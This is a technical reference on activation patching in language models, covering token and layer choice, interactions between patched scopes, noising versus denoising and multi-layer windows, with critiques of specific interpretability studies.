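Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, found the same kind of mixed answer across a much wider range of tasks. They built 15 datasets in which a model has to find something in a context, such as a story, a translation or code, and tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They designed the datasets so that any prompt's question also makes sense for any other prompt's context. Suppose the source asks which city a story about Valencia takes place in, and the receiving prompt asks for the main character of a story about Bob in Paris.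 In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, patching the last token had three different results.

| Patched layer | Typical answer | What the model has combined |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | The receiver's question and story |
| 15 to 16 | Paris | The source's question and the receiver's story |
| After 27 | Valencia | The source's question and story |

At layers 15 and 16, the last token evidently holds the question but not yet the answer. The remaining layers use the patched-in question to search the story still in the prompt. The study found this effect in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, with the mixed answer reaching at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to correct answers. The result also held when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the patched state seems to carry the meaning of the question and not just its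 wording or position.

A logit difference between "Valencia" and "Bob" would be a poor measure of this, because the patch mainly affects a third word in the middle layers. If the patch lowered both words' logits equally, R would be 0 while the model confidently answered "Paris". Counting only answers of "Valencia" would place the first strong effect near layer 27 instead of layer 15.

The model probably processes the question even earlier than layer 15. Accuracy on the mixed answer jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15, and Variengien and Winsor doubt that one layer could turn the words of a question into a usable request. They suggest that much of this work happens earlier, at the question's tokens, and that the jump occurs when attention moves the result to the last position. Patching at the question's tokens could test this in a way that last-token patching cannot.

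### What a success or a null allows one to conclude

A successful single-token patch shows that the copied state is enough to change the answer at that layer, even with corrupted states everywhere else, so the relevant information has reached the token by then. But, as the arithmetic results suggest, the model may not have finished using that information, which may also be available elsewhere.

A null result shows only that the clean state at that token and layer was not enough by itself. The information might not have reached that token by that layer, the remaining layers might use the corrupted version from other tokens, or several tokens might each carry part of it. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports an extreme case in which no single-position patch in any of 28 layers transferred a task, while patching several positions together did so up to 96% of the time.

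The negative-instruction study, *Semantic Gravity Wells*, correctly attributes its null result in early layers to the unpatched positions, which later layers can still read. It does not conclude that the model ignores the instruction before layer 18.

The study also calls for caution about its late-layer results. It uses 250 prompts that each forbid a word, as in "Do not use the word Paris", and patches Qwen2.5-7B at the position where the model starts its answer. The model obeyed the order in 125 prompts and used the forbidden word in the other 125. The table gives the average change in the forbidden word's probability when the patch replaces the state with the one from the run without the order.

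| Prompts | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order obeyed | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Order broken | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

Layer 27 is the last layer, so a patch there must exactly restore the word's probability from the run without the order. The +0.38 at that layer is therefore the full amount by which the order had lowered the probability, and doesn't show that layer 27 has a special role. The last token carried at most 18% of this effect by layer 25 and 63% by layer 26. In the prompts where the model disobeyed the order, the order had raised the word's probability on average, and the patch removed this whole increase by about layer 23.

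The same order therefore appears at two different depths at the same token, depending on whether it worked. An average over all 250 prompts would have hidden this, because it would have dipped slightly below zero around layer 24 and ended at about +0.13, which would look like a weak effect confined to the last two layers.

Patching the last token at an early layer is also a weak control when it has no effect. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies models that take speech as input, and patches the answer position at layer 26 of a Qwen model to transfer information about how a sentence was spoken. As a control, it applies the same patch at layer 1, finds almost no effect, and concludes that swapping states does not change answers in general. But after one layer, the two runs probably still have nearly the same state at the answer position, so the control patch changes very little. Inserting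 a state from an unrelated recording at layer 26 would be a stronger test because it would disturb the model about as much as the real patch.

### The choice of token

A single-token patch need not target the last token, and two neighbouring tokens can give opposite results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined how models write the second line of a rhyming couplet. A prompt might begin with the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," with "fear" replacing "fright" in the corrupted version. They copied the corrupted state into the clean run at one token, either the last word of the line or the newline after it, and counted how often the new second line rhymed with "fear". They used five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples from each pair at every layer.

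| Model | Highest rate, last word | Highest rate, newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | Near zero |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.86 | Near zero |
| Gemma-3-27B | High in early layers | 0.63, at layer 33 |

In Qwen3-32B the two positions are adjacent, because the tokenizer combines the comma and the newline into one token. Patching either position replaces one state at one layer. Patching the newline, a natural place for a model to plan the next line, would have shown no effect on the rhyme at any layer, while patching one token to the left would have shown a large effect.

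The word that completes the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the newline, and the model can attend back to "fright" or "fear" when it predicts that word. The architecture therefore does not force the newline's curve to rise towards the end of the network, as it would for the next token. Most of the models do seem to attend back to the earlier word. In Gemma-3-27B, the exception, the effect of the first line's last word drops sharply around layer 30 of 62, and the effect of the newline rises at the same depth. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which attend almost exclusively from the newline to the first line's last word. The comma between that word and the newline, a separate token in Gemma, had almost no effect at any layer.

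When patching the newline at one layer has no effect, later layers may have restored the original rhyme there, so Ma and Rui also patched the newline at every layer at once. The second line then took the new rhyme in 67% of samples in Gemma-3-27B but only 1% in Qwen3-32B, where the same patch at the last word worked 76% of the time. This makes the null result in Qwen much more convincing than the single-layer sweep alone did. Linear probes would have suggested the opposite, because they could predict the rhyme from the newline's state in the largest model of all three families. With only five pairs of prompts, the rates are uncertain (the 95% interval for a rate of 0.74 runs from 0.55 to 0.93), but the difference between the two tokens is far larger than this uncertainty.

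The patched token can also be one that the model generated. In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a written procedure, which they call a skill, and a retrieved document that partly contradicts it. For example, the skill might require vegan cooking while the document contains a tiramisu recipe with eggs and mascarpone. They measured the model's preference for answers that follow the skill, as a difference in log-probability, in this run and in one where the document agreed with the skill. The gap between the two runs usually peaked within the first few generated tokens. They chose a "decisive step" near that peak and copied states from the agreeing run into the conflicting one.

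In Gemma-3-12B, patching the state at the decisive step, a single token, moved the preference towards valid answers by 4.963. Patching the whole retrieved document moved it by only 0.465, and patching the skill had almost no effect. The effects ranked in the same order in the three other models. Patching more tokens therefore does not guarantee a larger effect. Jiang and colleagues conclude that by the time the answer begins, the model has combined the conflicting information into the state at the decisive step.

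The comparison favours the decisive step, though. The skill comes first in the prompt and has the same wording in both runs, so the causal mask guarantees that its states match at every layer. Patching them replaces each state with a copy of itself, which would give the same null result even if the skill were crucial to the answer. The researchers measure the preference at the decisive step, so a patch there in the late layers must transfer most of the difference in the next prediction, just as it would at the last token of a prompt.

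The result for the retrieved document depends heavily on depth. At the embeddings, replacing the conflicting document with an agreeing one of the same length would close the entire gap that the prompts create. Jiang and colleagues patched all three targets at the same layer but do not report which one. Another of their experiments suggests that the document still matters when the answer begins. Replacing only what the document's tokens contribute to the decisive step through attention moved Gemma's preference by 1.247, more than twice the effect of patching the document's states. They also caution that the decisive step is "not intended to identify a unique mechanistic location". A sweep over layers would show where the document loses influence and the generated token gains it, which a comparison at one layer cannot do.

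## Effects spread over many tokens

If the later layers draw the answer from several tokens at once, the tokens that are still corrupted can outweigh the single patched one, leaving the output unchanged. Patching each token in turn then has no effect, even though patching the whole group would restore the answer. A single-token sweep therefore can't distinguish irrelevant tokens from those that affect the output only as a group.

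### Interaction between two scopes

Write E(S) for the recovery from patching scope S at a given layer. For two scopes A and B with no tokens in common, the interaction is

I(A, B) = E(A and B together) − E(A) − E(B).

When the interaction is zero, the two separate patches predict the joint one.

| How the later layers use A and B | E(A) | E(B) | E(A and B together) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
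| They add the two contributions | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Either one suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| They need both | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* calls these cases ADDER, OR and AND gates. Merkel's name is an AND gate if the model recognises her only by her full name, since patching "Angela" or "Merkel" alone then restores nothing. Real results often fall between these cases. In Laya at layer 16, patching the names and the markers separately recovers 0.46 more in total than patching them together, so their interaction is probably about −0.46.

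Noising reverses the sign. Suppose A and B together contain every token whose state differs between the runs. By the complement identity, noising A creates the same hybrid as denoising B, so D(A) = 1 − E(B) and D(B) = 1 − E(A). Noising both removes the whole gap. The noising interaction is therefore

1 − (1 − E(B)) − (1 − E(A)) = E(A) + E(B) − 1,

which is −I(A, B), because E(A and B together) is 1. This change of sign is why noising finds the inputs of an AND gate and denoising those of an OR gate.

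### A vote among five tokens

Patching in both directions doesn't always help. Suppose five tokens each hold +1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and the model gives the clean answer whenever their sum is positive.

| Number of tokens patched | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
| Recovery, scored by the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

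Patching any one or two of the five tokens doesn't change the answer, but patching any three does. Noising gives the same pattern, because corrupting one or two tokens of the clean run leaves a clean majority. No single token is therefore sufficient or necessary, although the five together fully determine the answer. Every pairwise interaction is zero (0 − 0 − 0 = 0), so testing pairs for interactions would find nothing either.

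The result also depends on the output measure. If the experimenter can measure the sum directly, for instance as a logit difference, each patched token adds 0.2 to the recovery and a single-token sweep finds all five. The contributions are additive, and the threshold appears only because the experimenter counts switched answers. A row of zeros in that count is therefore much weaker evidence of an interaction than a row of zeros in the logit difference.

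### Demonstrations of a task

Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. The examples all show the same task, so it would be unsurprising if the model combined them in a vote-like way. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* tests this mainly in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. Each prompt contains five examples followed by a new input. The eight tasks include writing a word in capitals, repeating it, counting its letters and doubling a number, and they give 56 ordered pairs of source and target tasks.

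For each pair, the researchers ran ten source prompts and averaged their states at each position. They wrote the averages into a target prompt and counted a transfer if the model applied the source task to the new input. The table gives results for single positions at every layer, and for larger scopes at layer 8 with capitals as the source task and repetition as the target task.

| Tokens replaced | Transfer |
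|---|---|
| Last token of the demonstrations, any layer | 0% |
| First token of the new input, any layer | 0% |
| The whole last demonstration, layer 8 | 0% |
| The inputs of all five demonstrations, layer 8 | 0% |
| The outputs of all five demonstrations, layer 8 | 94% |
| All demonstration tokens, layer 8 | 96% |

On three pairs of tasks that transferred well, the researchers also replaced random subsets of the roughly 19 output tokens. Replacing up to three tokens gave no transfer, seven gave 1%, ten gave 10% and all gave 90%. If the task were decided by a simple majority of tokens, it would have switched at ten. The threshold seems to be higher, perhaps because the unpatched tokens, including the inputs, also push the output towards the target task.

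The study concludes that each output token contributes necessary information, but it tested no subset between ten and the full set, so a threshold of 14 would fit the data equally well. Another control fits a threshold better than strict necessity, because placing the source states at the wrong demonstration positions still produced 55% transfer on the pair in the table, compared with 95% at the right positions.

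High transfer was also rare, with only 7 of the 56 pairs reaching 50%. The reported mean is 16.7%, though the study's full table of pairs averages about 12%. All seven high-scoring pairs come from four tasks. One of the perfect scores has capitals as the source and doubling as the target. A number has no capital form, so the correct "capitals" answer is presumably the number itself, and a model that merely copied its input would count as a success. The 96% therefore comes from a favourable pair, and for most pairs there is no evidence that a joint patch can transfer the task.

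Averaging the source states makes the layer curve hard to interpret. For the pair in the table, transfer was 5% at layer 0, 15% at layer 4, 96% at layer 8, 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. The study takes the peak as the stage at which the model settles on a task. But copying all the demonstration states from one source prompt with matching token counts should have produced high transfer from the start, because doing this after the first block is almost the same as swapping the demonstrations in the text.

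An average over ten unrelated words does not match any real demonstration. By layer 8, the states apparently contain something shared by prompts for the same task, which averaging preserves. The rise to 96% therefore probably shows when this shared content forms, while the later fall resembles the usual decline in a changed-region patch's effect. The peak at layer 8 is specific to averaged patches, and a patch from a single prompt could peak at a much earlier layer.

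The null results for single positions have limits. The study tested the last demonstration token and the first token of the new input at every layer, and a separator token at layer 14. In the early layers, an averaged patch at the first token of the new input would blend ten different words and erase at least part of the word the model has to transform, so the model could hardly give the correct source-task answer even if the patch had transferred the task. More importantly, the study did not test the final token of the prompt, where earlier research found that one patch can be enough.

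### Task vectors at the final token

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". Their procedure separates the task from the particular question:

1. Give the model the demonstrations followed by a dummy input, such as "Plum →".
2. Save the state at the final arrow after some layer. This is the task vector.
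3. Run the model on "Corn →" without any demonstrations, and replace the arrow's state at the same layer with the task vector.

They tested 18 tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, using separate data to choose the best layer. Patching this one token preserved about 80% to 90% of the models' accuracy with demonstrations. Without the patch or demonstrations, accuracy was 10% to 20%.

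Unlike an ordinary last-token curve, this one does not have to end high. A patch after the last layer must reproduce the prediction for the dummy input, here the colour of a plum. A patch at the embeddings does nothing, because both prompts end in the same arrow. The peak that Hendel and colleagues found at intermediate layers is therefore evidence that, at those layers, the arrow carries the task but the model has not yet applied it to the new input.

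The patched prompts had no demonstrations, so there may have been no other tokens that could counteract the patch. Hendel and colleagues also ran the test with conflicting demonstrations, showing a model examples of one task and inserting a task vector for another.

| Task in the demonstrations | Task in the patched vector | Accuracy on the patched task |
|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capital letter | 0.77 |
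| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.95 |

Patching a single token can thus override a full set of demonstrations if the token and layer are the right ones. This is likely because, by the middle layers, the activation at the final arrow already combines the evidence from the demonstrations, and the later layers mostly use this result instead of drawing on the demonstrations again. In the voting example, the patch would replace the result of the count rather than a single vote.

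*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) also produces task behaviour with one vector, but adds it to the final token's state instead of replacing that state. Adding the vector has almost no effect in the late layers, and the drop is sharpest in the largest models. This would be expected if the vector specifies a task but not an answer, because later layers would still have to carry out the task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) mentions that combining states from several arrows and layers can strengthen task vectors, so the final arrow may not hold all the useful information.

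*Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares patching the last token with patching the answer tokens of all the demonstrations together in LLaMA-7B. A model can recognise one of the tasks, naming a country's capital, from a single example. Other tasks require a rule that only several examples can establish, such as answering 1 for strings of more than five characters and 0 for shorter ones.

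For capitals, patching the last token worked as well as real demonstrations, as long as the source prompt contained at least three examples. Patching the answer tokens also helped, but at earlier layers. Zheng and colleagues infer that the information starts at the answer tokens and later converges on the last token. The apparent depth of the same task in the same model therefore depends on which tokens the experimenter patches.

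For the categorisation rules, the last-token patch did little better than guessing, which would score 0.5.

| Rule | Normal demonstrations | Last-token patch | Patch at all answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| String length, letters a and b only | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| String length, all letters | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Digit of 5 or more | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Second number at least as large as the first, 16 demonstrations | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

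The joint patch did better in every row but closed only about half of the gap between guessing and normal accuracy. Averaging the last token's state over many prompts brought the last-token patch closer to the joint patch, and on the digit rule the averaged patch reached 0.62, slightly above the joint patch. The contrast between a single task vector and distributed rule vectors is therefore less sharp than the paper suggests. Still, a last-token patch transfers some tasks far better than others, so a null result on one task is weak evidence that it will fail on another.

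### A trained prefix before a syllogism

The syllogism results at the start of this reference came from one group of 24 cases. The table gives averages from *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* for three models, at the latest layer tested before the final one. R is the share of the trained prefix's effect that a patch undoes.

| Model | Layer | All prompt tokens | Answer token | Syllogism tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
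| Qwen3.6 MoE | 35 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 of 36 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 of 60 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The answer token is the position from which the model predicts its verdict. In Qwen3.6, patching it after layer 35 removes almost none of the prefix's effect, so the remaining five layers must bring back nearly all of that effect from other positions. Patching all the prompt tokens leaves the prefix as the only source of disturbance. The missing 0.20 therefore comes from the prefix through those five layers, either directly or through prompt tokens that they disturb again.

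Subtracting the effects of the two narrow patches from that of the broad one leaves 0.75. Some of this remainder may come from the question and the answer-format instructions, which neither narrow patch covers, so it can't all be assumed to be an interaction. The experiment shows only that the two obvious narrow patches miss most of the effect. The prefix might act mainly through a few instruction tokens, in which case a single well-chosen patch could undo most of the change. The effect could also be spread so widely that no small group of tokens is enough. Patching the question and instructions without the answer token would help to separate these explanations.

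### When the score spreads the effect

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* reports two single-token sweeps with very different results. TabPFN predicts a missing value in the test rows of a table from other rows where the value is known. In the simplest task, each row has three features and the target is a·b + c. With one test row, the sweep covered 265 tokens. Patching the test row's label token, where the model forms its prediction, recovered 100% of the gap, and no other token recovered a noticeable share. With 64 test rows, the sweep covered 328 tokens, and no single token recovered the prediction at any layer.

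The model may have done the same computation in the second case. The experiment averages the score over all 64 test rows, so if they contribute equally, perfectly restoring one row closes only 1/64 of the gap, or about 1.6%. This is the adding case, and it does not require any interaction between rows. The gap between the averaged clean and corrupted predictions was also small, which makes R unreliable. The temporal-preference study similarly suggested that its attention effect at layer 18 came from many small contributions, though these would come from different tokens of a single prompt.

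Another experiment in the TabPFN study supports this explanation. The researchers patched the attention output at the label position in all 512 rows at once, instead of patching one token in one row. Recovery was near zero in the early layers but rose to about 100% by the last of the 18 layers. The label position therefore carries the prediction when there are many rows, and patching it can recover the prediction as long as the patch covers every row that the score includes.

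The same study uses two other results as evidence of distributed computation, and neither is convincing. Patching the entire residual stream recovers about 100% at every layer, which the paper describes as consistent with "a highly distributed representation", but a whole-position patch must give this result however information is distributed in the model.

The other result comes from a task where the target is the square of the sum of 50 features. Patching the attention output for any one group of features recovered almost nothing, which the paper attributes to the global nature of the calculation. But restoring even one corrupted feature should recover part of the effect. The corruption adds 3 to each of ten features, which raises the sum by 30 and its square by 900 on average. Restoring one of those features would reduce the average increase in the square to 27² = 729, closing 19% of the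 gap. The model's poor predictions on such unusual inputs may partly explain the null result, as may the fact that the patch replaces only what attention adds and leaves the corrupted feature in the residual stream.

### A head that needs the right surroundings

Parts of the state at a single token can also interact. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* tests Qwen2.5-7B on finding the largest of two or three numbers. With two numbers, an attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the second number's position, so the state there holds both. MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 then compare them.

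To find the heads that copy numbers, the researchers patched one head's output at a time. They report that writing a single head's clean output into an otherwise corrupted residual stream has almost no effect, so they also restored the state from layer 13 at the same position. With three numbers they restored the whole state, and with two they restored only the direction that represents the second number.

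This resembles the case where the model needs both A and B, with the head's output as A and the restored state as B. A possible explanation is that many of the comparison neurons in layer 14 respond only when the two numbers fall within particular ranges, so changing the representation of one number may have no effect if the other is outside its range.

A joint patch of this kind needs a baseline, because the restored state may recover much of the answer without the head, and reporting only the joint recovery would attribute that part to the head as well. The head's contribution in clean surroundings is E(head and state together) − E(state), so the researchers also show the effect of the state alone. If E(head) is close to zero, this difference is roughly the interaction between the head and the state.

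### Interactions inside a single noising patch

An interaction can affect a result even when the experimenter patches only one scope. Let S′ again be all the positions outside S. The complement identity gives D(S) = 1 − E(S′), and patching S and S′ together recovers everything, so

D(S) = E(S) + I(S, S′).

Noising a scope therefore measures its denoising effect plus its interaction with the rest of the layer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for component patches, where the interaction is between the component and all the routes that bypass it, including the residual stream.

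They also show that three things limit the size of this interaction: how much the component's output differs between the prompts, how much everything that bypasses the component differs, and how far the later computation departs from simple addition. If any of these is zero, so is the interaction. Noising and denoising should therefore agree when the prompts are closely matched. In GPT-2 small, the two methods ranked attention heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation fell to 0.509 on prompts like Nanda's example about John and Mary when the corrupted prompt used three different names.

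In this second task, an individual head's measured effect can depend heavily on whether it is noised or denoised. Head 9 in layer 9 helps copy the correct name to the output. Denoising it raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head, but noising it lowered the difference by only 0.294, the twelfth largest. The interaction was −2.281. Heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Denoising them does almost nothing, because the rest of the network is still processing a prompt without a repetition, but noising them breaks a mechanism that the clean run uses.

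A negative interaction might suggest that other heads can take over, as when either of two heads suffices. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by first disabling the main name-copying heads. The effect of noising head 2 in layer 10 then rose from 0.05 to 0.31, so that head does act as a backup. For three other supposed backups, the effect hardly changed. A head's interaction with everything else therefore does not identify which head it interacts with.

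Noising and denoising can agree even when tokens interact. In the five-token vote, the two directions give the same result for every scope, so I(S, S′) is always zero. The interactions appear only when one breaks the joint effect down by groups of tokens, as a second theorem in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* does. In that theorem, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects plus one term for each group of two or more tokens. Each term is the part of the group's effect that its smaller subgroups don't account for. For the vote, the terms are as follows.

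| Group size | Number of groups | Interaction term for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | +1 | +10 |
| 4 | 5 | −3 | −15 |
| 5 | 1 | +6 | +6 |

The totals add up to 1, the effect of patching all five tokens. The separate interaction terms are hard to interpret, and their number grows quickly. A group of k tokens has 2ᵏ − k − 1 interaction terms, or 524,268 for the 19 output tokens in the in-context-learning study. Experimenters can realistically measure interactions only between a few larger groups of tokens.

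Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised two groups of heads in GPT-2 small, separately and together, patching each head at every position. Noising the 26 heads of the published circuit for the task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and noising the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Noising all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than noising the circuit alone, so the interaction was −2.52. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit is noised. Noising only the full set of 144 would therefore underestimate how much the circuit contributes.

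### What single patches leave undetermined

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, asked how many different mechanisms would fit the same set of single-site results. Tokens patched at one layer provide a simple illustration. Let a and b be the amounts by which two patches move their tokens, and suppose the score is a polynomial in a and b of degree three or less. It has ten terms:

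1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab², b³.

Patching only one token leaves either a or b at zero, so the terms ab, a²b and ab² are also zero. Two models that differ only in these terms would give identical results in every single-token experiment, whatever the patch size, but could respond very differently when both tokens are patched together.

The three invisible terms make up 30.0% of the total. With five tokens, single patches reveal 16 of the 56 terms, leaving 71.4% undetermined. With 19 tokens, 96% would be undetermined. Kadu and colleagues derive the same 30.0% and 71.4% for components in successive layers, where patching an earlier component also changes the later ones. Their result holds as long as those changes are linear. If the connection between two components includes a normalisation step, the invisible terms start only at degree five, and if it includes a softmax, there are none.

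Real networks are not exactly linear, so in practice single-site patches give weak evidence of interactions rather than none. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. Single-site patches could in principle distinguish all the cubic mechanisms. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction that the theory predicts they will miss was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both sites were patched together. These figures measure how well each experiment could detect an interaction, not whether the models have one.

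To measure an interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues compare four runs: one with neither site changed, two with only one site changed, and one with both changed. The comparison uses the formula for I(A, B) in logits, provided that when they change only the earlier site, they hold the later one at its original output instead of letting it respond.

The researchers applied the test to the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 small, where S-Inhibition heads reduce attention to the repeated name and Name Mover heads copy the other name to the output. In the median run, changing an S-Inhibition head altered the effect of a Name Mover patch by only 2.62% of its typical size, though the largest deviation for an individual state was 17.4%. The researchers then set limits in advance on the size of this interaction and repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight templates. The interaction stayed within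 the limits for every template. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too small to separate from numerical noise.

On this connection, the later layers combine the two heads' outputs almost by addition. This result does not capture the main way S-Inhibition heads are thought to work, which is by changing where the Name Movers attend and therefore what they write. Vaidvanathan and colleagues let later heads respond and found larger interactions in the same circuit. Disabling one S-Inhibition head halved the effect of a later head that favours the wrong name, from −1.25 to −0.62. The choice of heads and prompts probably explains part of the difference, but two fixed outputs can also interact weakly even when one head strongly affects what the other computes.

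## Patching several layers at once

Most of the patches described so far replace states at one layer and let the later layers run as usual. At a patched token, those later layers can attend to tokens that are still corrupted and write some of the corrupted information back. Keeping the token's state clean over several layers prevents this, which can raise recovery and change the depth at which the behaviour appears to be located.

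### When holding a token clean makes a difference

In the common case where the changed region is an unbroken run of tokens, such as the name in the mother-tongue prompt, and the patch covers all of it, holding the patch at every layer from l onwards gives the same result as patching once after layer l. The name's tokens can attend only to each other and to earlier tokens, which have the same states in both runs, so once the patch makes the name's residual-stream states clean, they stay clean in every later layer. Holding matters only for a token that can attend to corrupted tokens outside the patch, such as a relay, the last token of the prompt, or a surname whose first name is still corrupted.

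The toy model shows how holding a patch across several layers changes the curve of a relay. Block 2 copies the value from A to B, and block 4 copies it from B to Z. A held patch replaces the state at each layer it covers with the clean state from the same layer.

| Patch | From layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, at this layer only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
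| B, at this layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z, at this layer only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Z, at this layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The held curve for B still shows when the value leaves B but no longer when it arrives, because a patch that starts at layer 0 also covers layers 2 and 3. The held curve for Z is 1 everywhere in any model, because the patch always includes the state that the model uses to predict the next token.

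*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses held patches to study how the model continues number sequences. Each sequence has 29 numbers, and the differences between neighbours start to repeat partway through. To predict the next number, the model has to find the right earlier difference and add it to the last number. In one example, the sequence ends in 450 and the matching earlier difference is −8 (from 417 to 409), so the answer is 442. The corrupted sequence is all 100s, so a successful patch should make the model add −8 to 100 and answer 92.

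They patched one token at a time, from a chosen layer to the end of the network, but never patched the last number or the final comma. In the same run, they gave the final comma its clean query vectors from the next layer onwards, since a row of 100s contains no information about which tokens it should attend to. They kept each patch in place through the later layers because they expected those layers to suppress a brief signal as noise. That is plausible here, because a token patched at only one layer would soon attend to the 100s around it.

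Only the token for 409 had a strong effect, and only when the patch started at about layer 14 or later. The evidence for that token is convincing because every patch included the same clean queries, yet patching the other tokens did little. The starting layer is harder to interpret. Linear probes could already detect the difference at that token after layer 7, and a patch that starts at layer 7 contains everything in a patch that starts at layer 14. The larger patch must therefore have included something that weakened its effect. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that earlier patches entangle the clean and corrupted sequences. If so, layer 14 is where the added clean states stop interfering, which need not be where the difference forms or where it first reaches the last token.

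### Windows of layers

Meng and colleagues found that restoring one MLP or attention output at one token in GPT-2 XL generally had a negligible effect, which they took as a sign that the information accumulates over many layers. They therefore restored ten consecutive outputs at a time, from four layers below the plotted layer to five above it.

Their largest MLP effect, 6.6 percentage points, came from a window centred on layer 17. The best attention window, centred on layer 32 at the last token of the prompt, raised the probability of the correct answer from 8.5% to 16.5%.

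A peak at layer 17 on such a plot shows the effect of patching layers 13 to 22 together. If a single layer k produced the whole effect, the curve would be high at every plotted layer from k − 5 to k + 4, and a threshold would place the onset five layers too early.

Zhang and Nanda compared these windows with patching each MLP layer separately and adding up the effects over the same window. The single-layer curve had only a weak peak, at layer 15. The joint patches gave a much higher peak than the sums when tested with the same noise corruption and probability score that Meng and colleagues used.

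| Layers in the window | Peak of joint patch, relative to summed single patches |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

They offer two explanations. The first is that when only one MLP's output is patched, the rest of the residual stream stays corrupted, so the next MLP still responds mostly to corrupted input. Patching a window of layers replaces that MLP's output too. The second is that several layers may together complete a step that none of them can complete alone.

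Measuring the effect in probability likely adds to the gap. Suppose each of five layers raises the log-odds of the answer by 0.13, independently of the others. Starting from 8.5%, patching one layer raises the probability to 9.6%, a gain of 1.1 points, and patching all five raises it to 15.1%, a gain of 6.6. The five separate gains sum to 5.3 points, so the joint patch appears 1.24 times as strong as the single patches combined, even though the layers do not interact. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20% when they measured the logit difference too.

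Summing single-layer effects can also count the same contribution twice, which lowers the ratio of the window's effect to the sum. The effect of patching layer 15 alone includes whatever layer 16 does in response, and the effect of patching layer 16 alone may include some of the same contribution. A joint patch counts this overlap only once. The ratio therefore reflects several influences, and a sharper peak does not mean a more accurate location. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers, using windows only if the single-layer effects are small, and attributing the result to the whole window.

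Meng and colleagues got better evidence for the MLPs from a different experiment over many layers. They inserted one clean residual-stream state at the subject's last token while freezing all the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Clean states from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this difference. Evidently, an early clean state works through what the later MLPs compute from it, and the state at higher layers already contains the results. The experiment does not require choosing a window, but it gives only a rough range of layers.

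### Choosing layers that are not adjacent

The layers in a joint patch need not be adjacent. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied prompts in which every worked example has the same label. After eight examples labelled "cat", small language models also labelled descriptions of dogs "cat". Liu replaced the attention outputs at the last token with those from a prompt that had the same question but a balanced mix of labels.

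In Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, patching layers 7, 10 and 11 together raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 for the balanced prompt. The average recovery was 98.4%, with a 95% interval from 84% to 112%. Patched separately, the layers recovered 47.8%, 25.9% and 42.4%, which sum to 116%, so their contributions overlap somewhat.

In Llama-3.2-1B, also with 16 layers, the relation was reversed. The best single layer recovered only 6.7%, so the separate effects of any five layers sum to at most 33.5%, but patching layers 7, 9, 10, 14 and 15 together recovered 89.2%. From a single-layer sweep alone, a reader would have concluded that attention at the last token hardly mattered. This is probably partly because, after a patch at one layer, attention in the unpatched layers keeps bringing in "cat" from the examples. The curvature of the probability score may also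 contribute.

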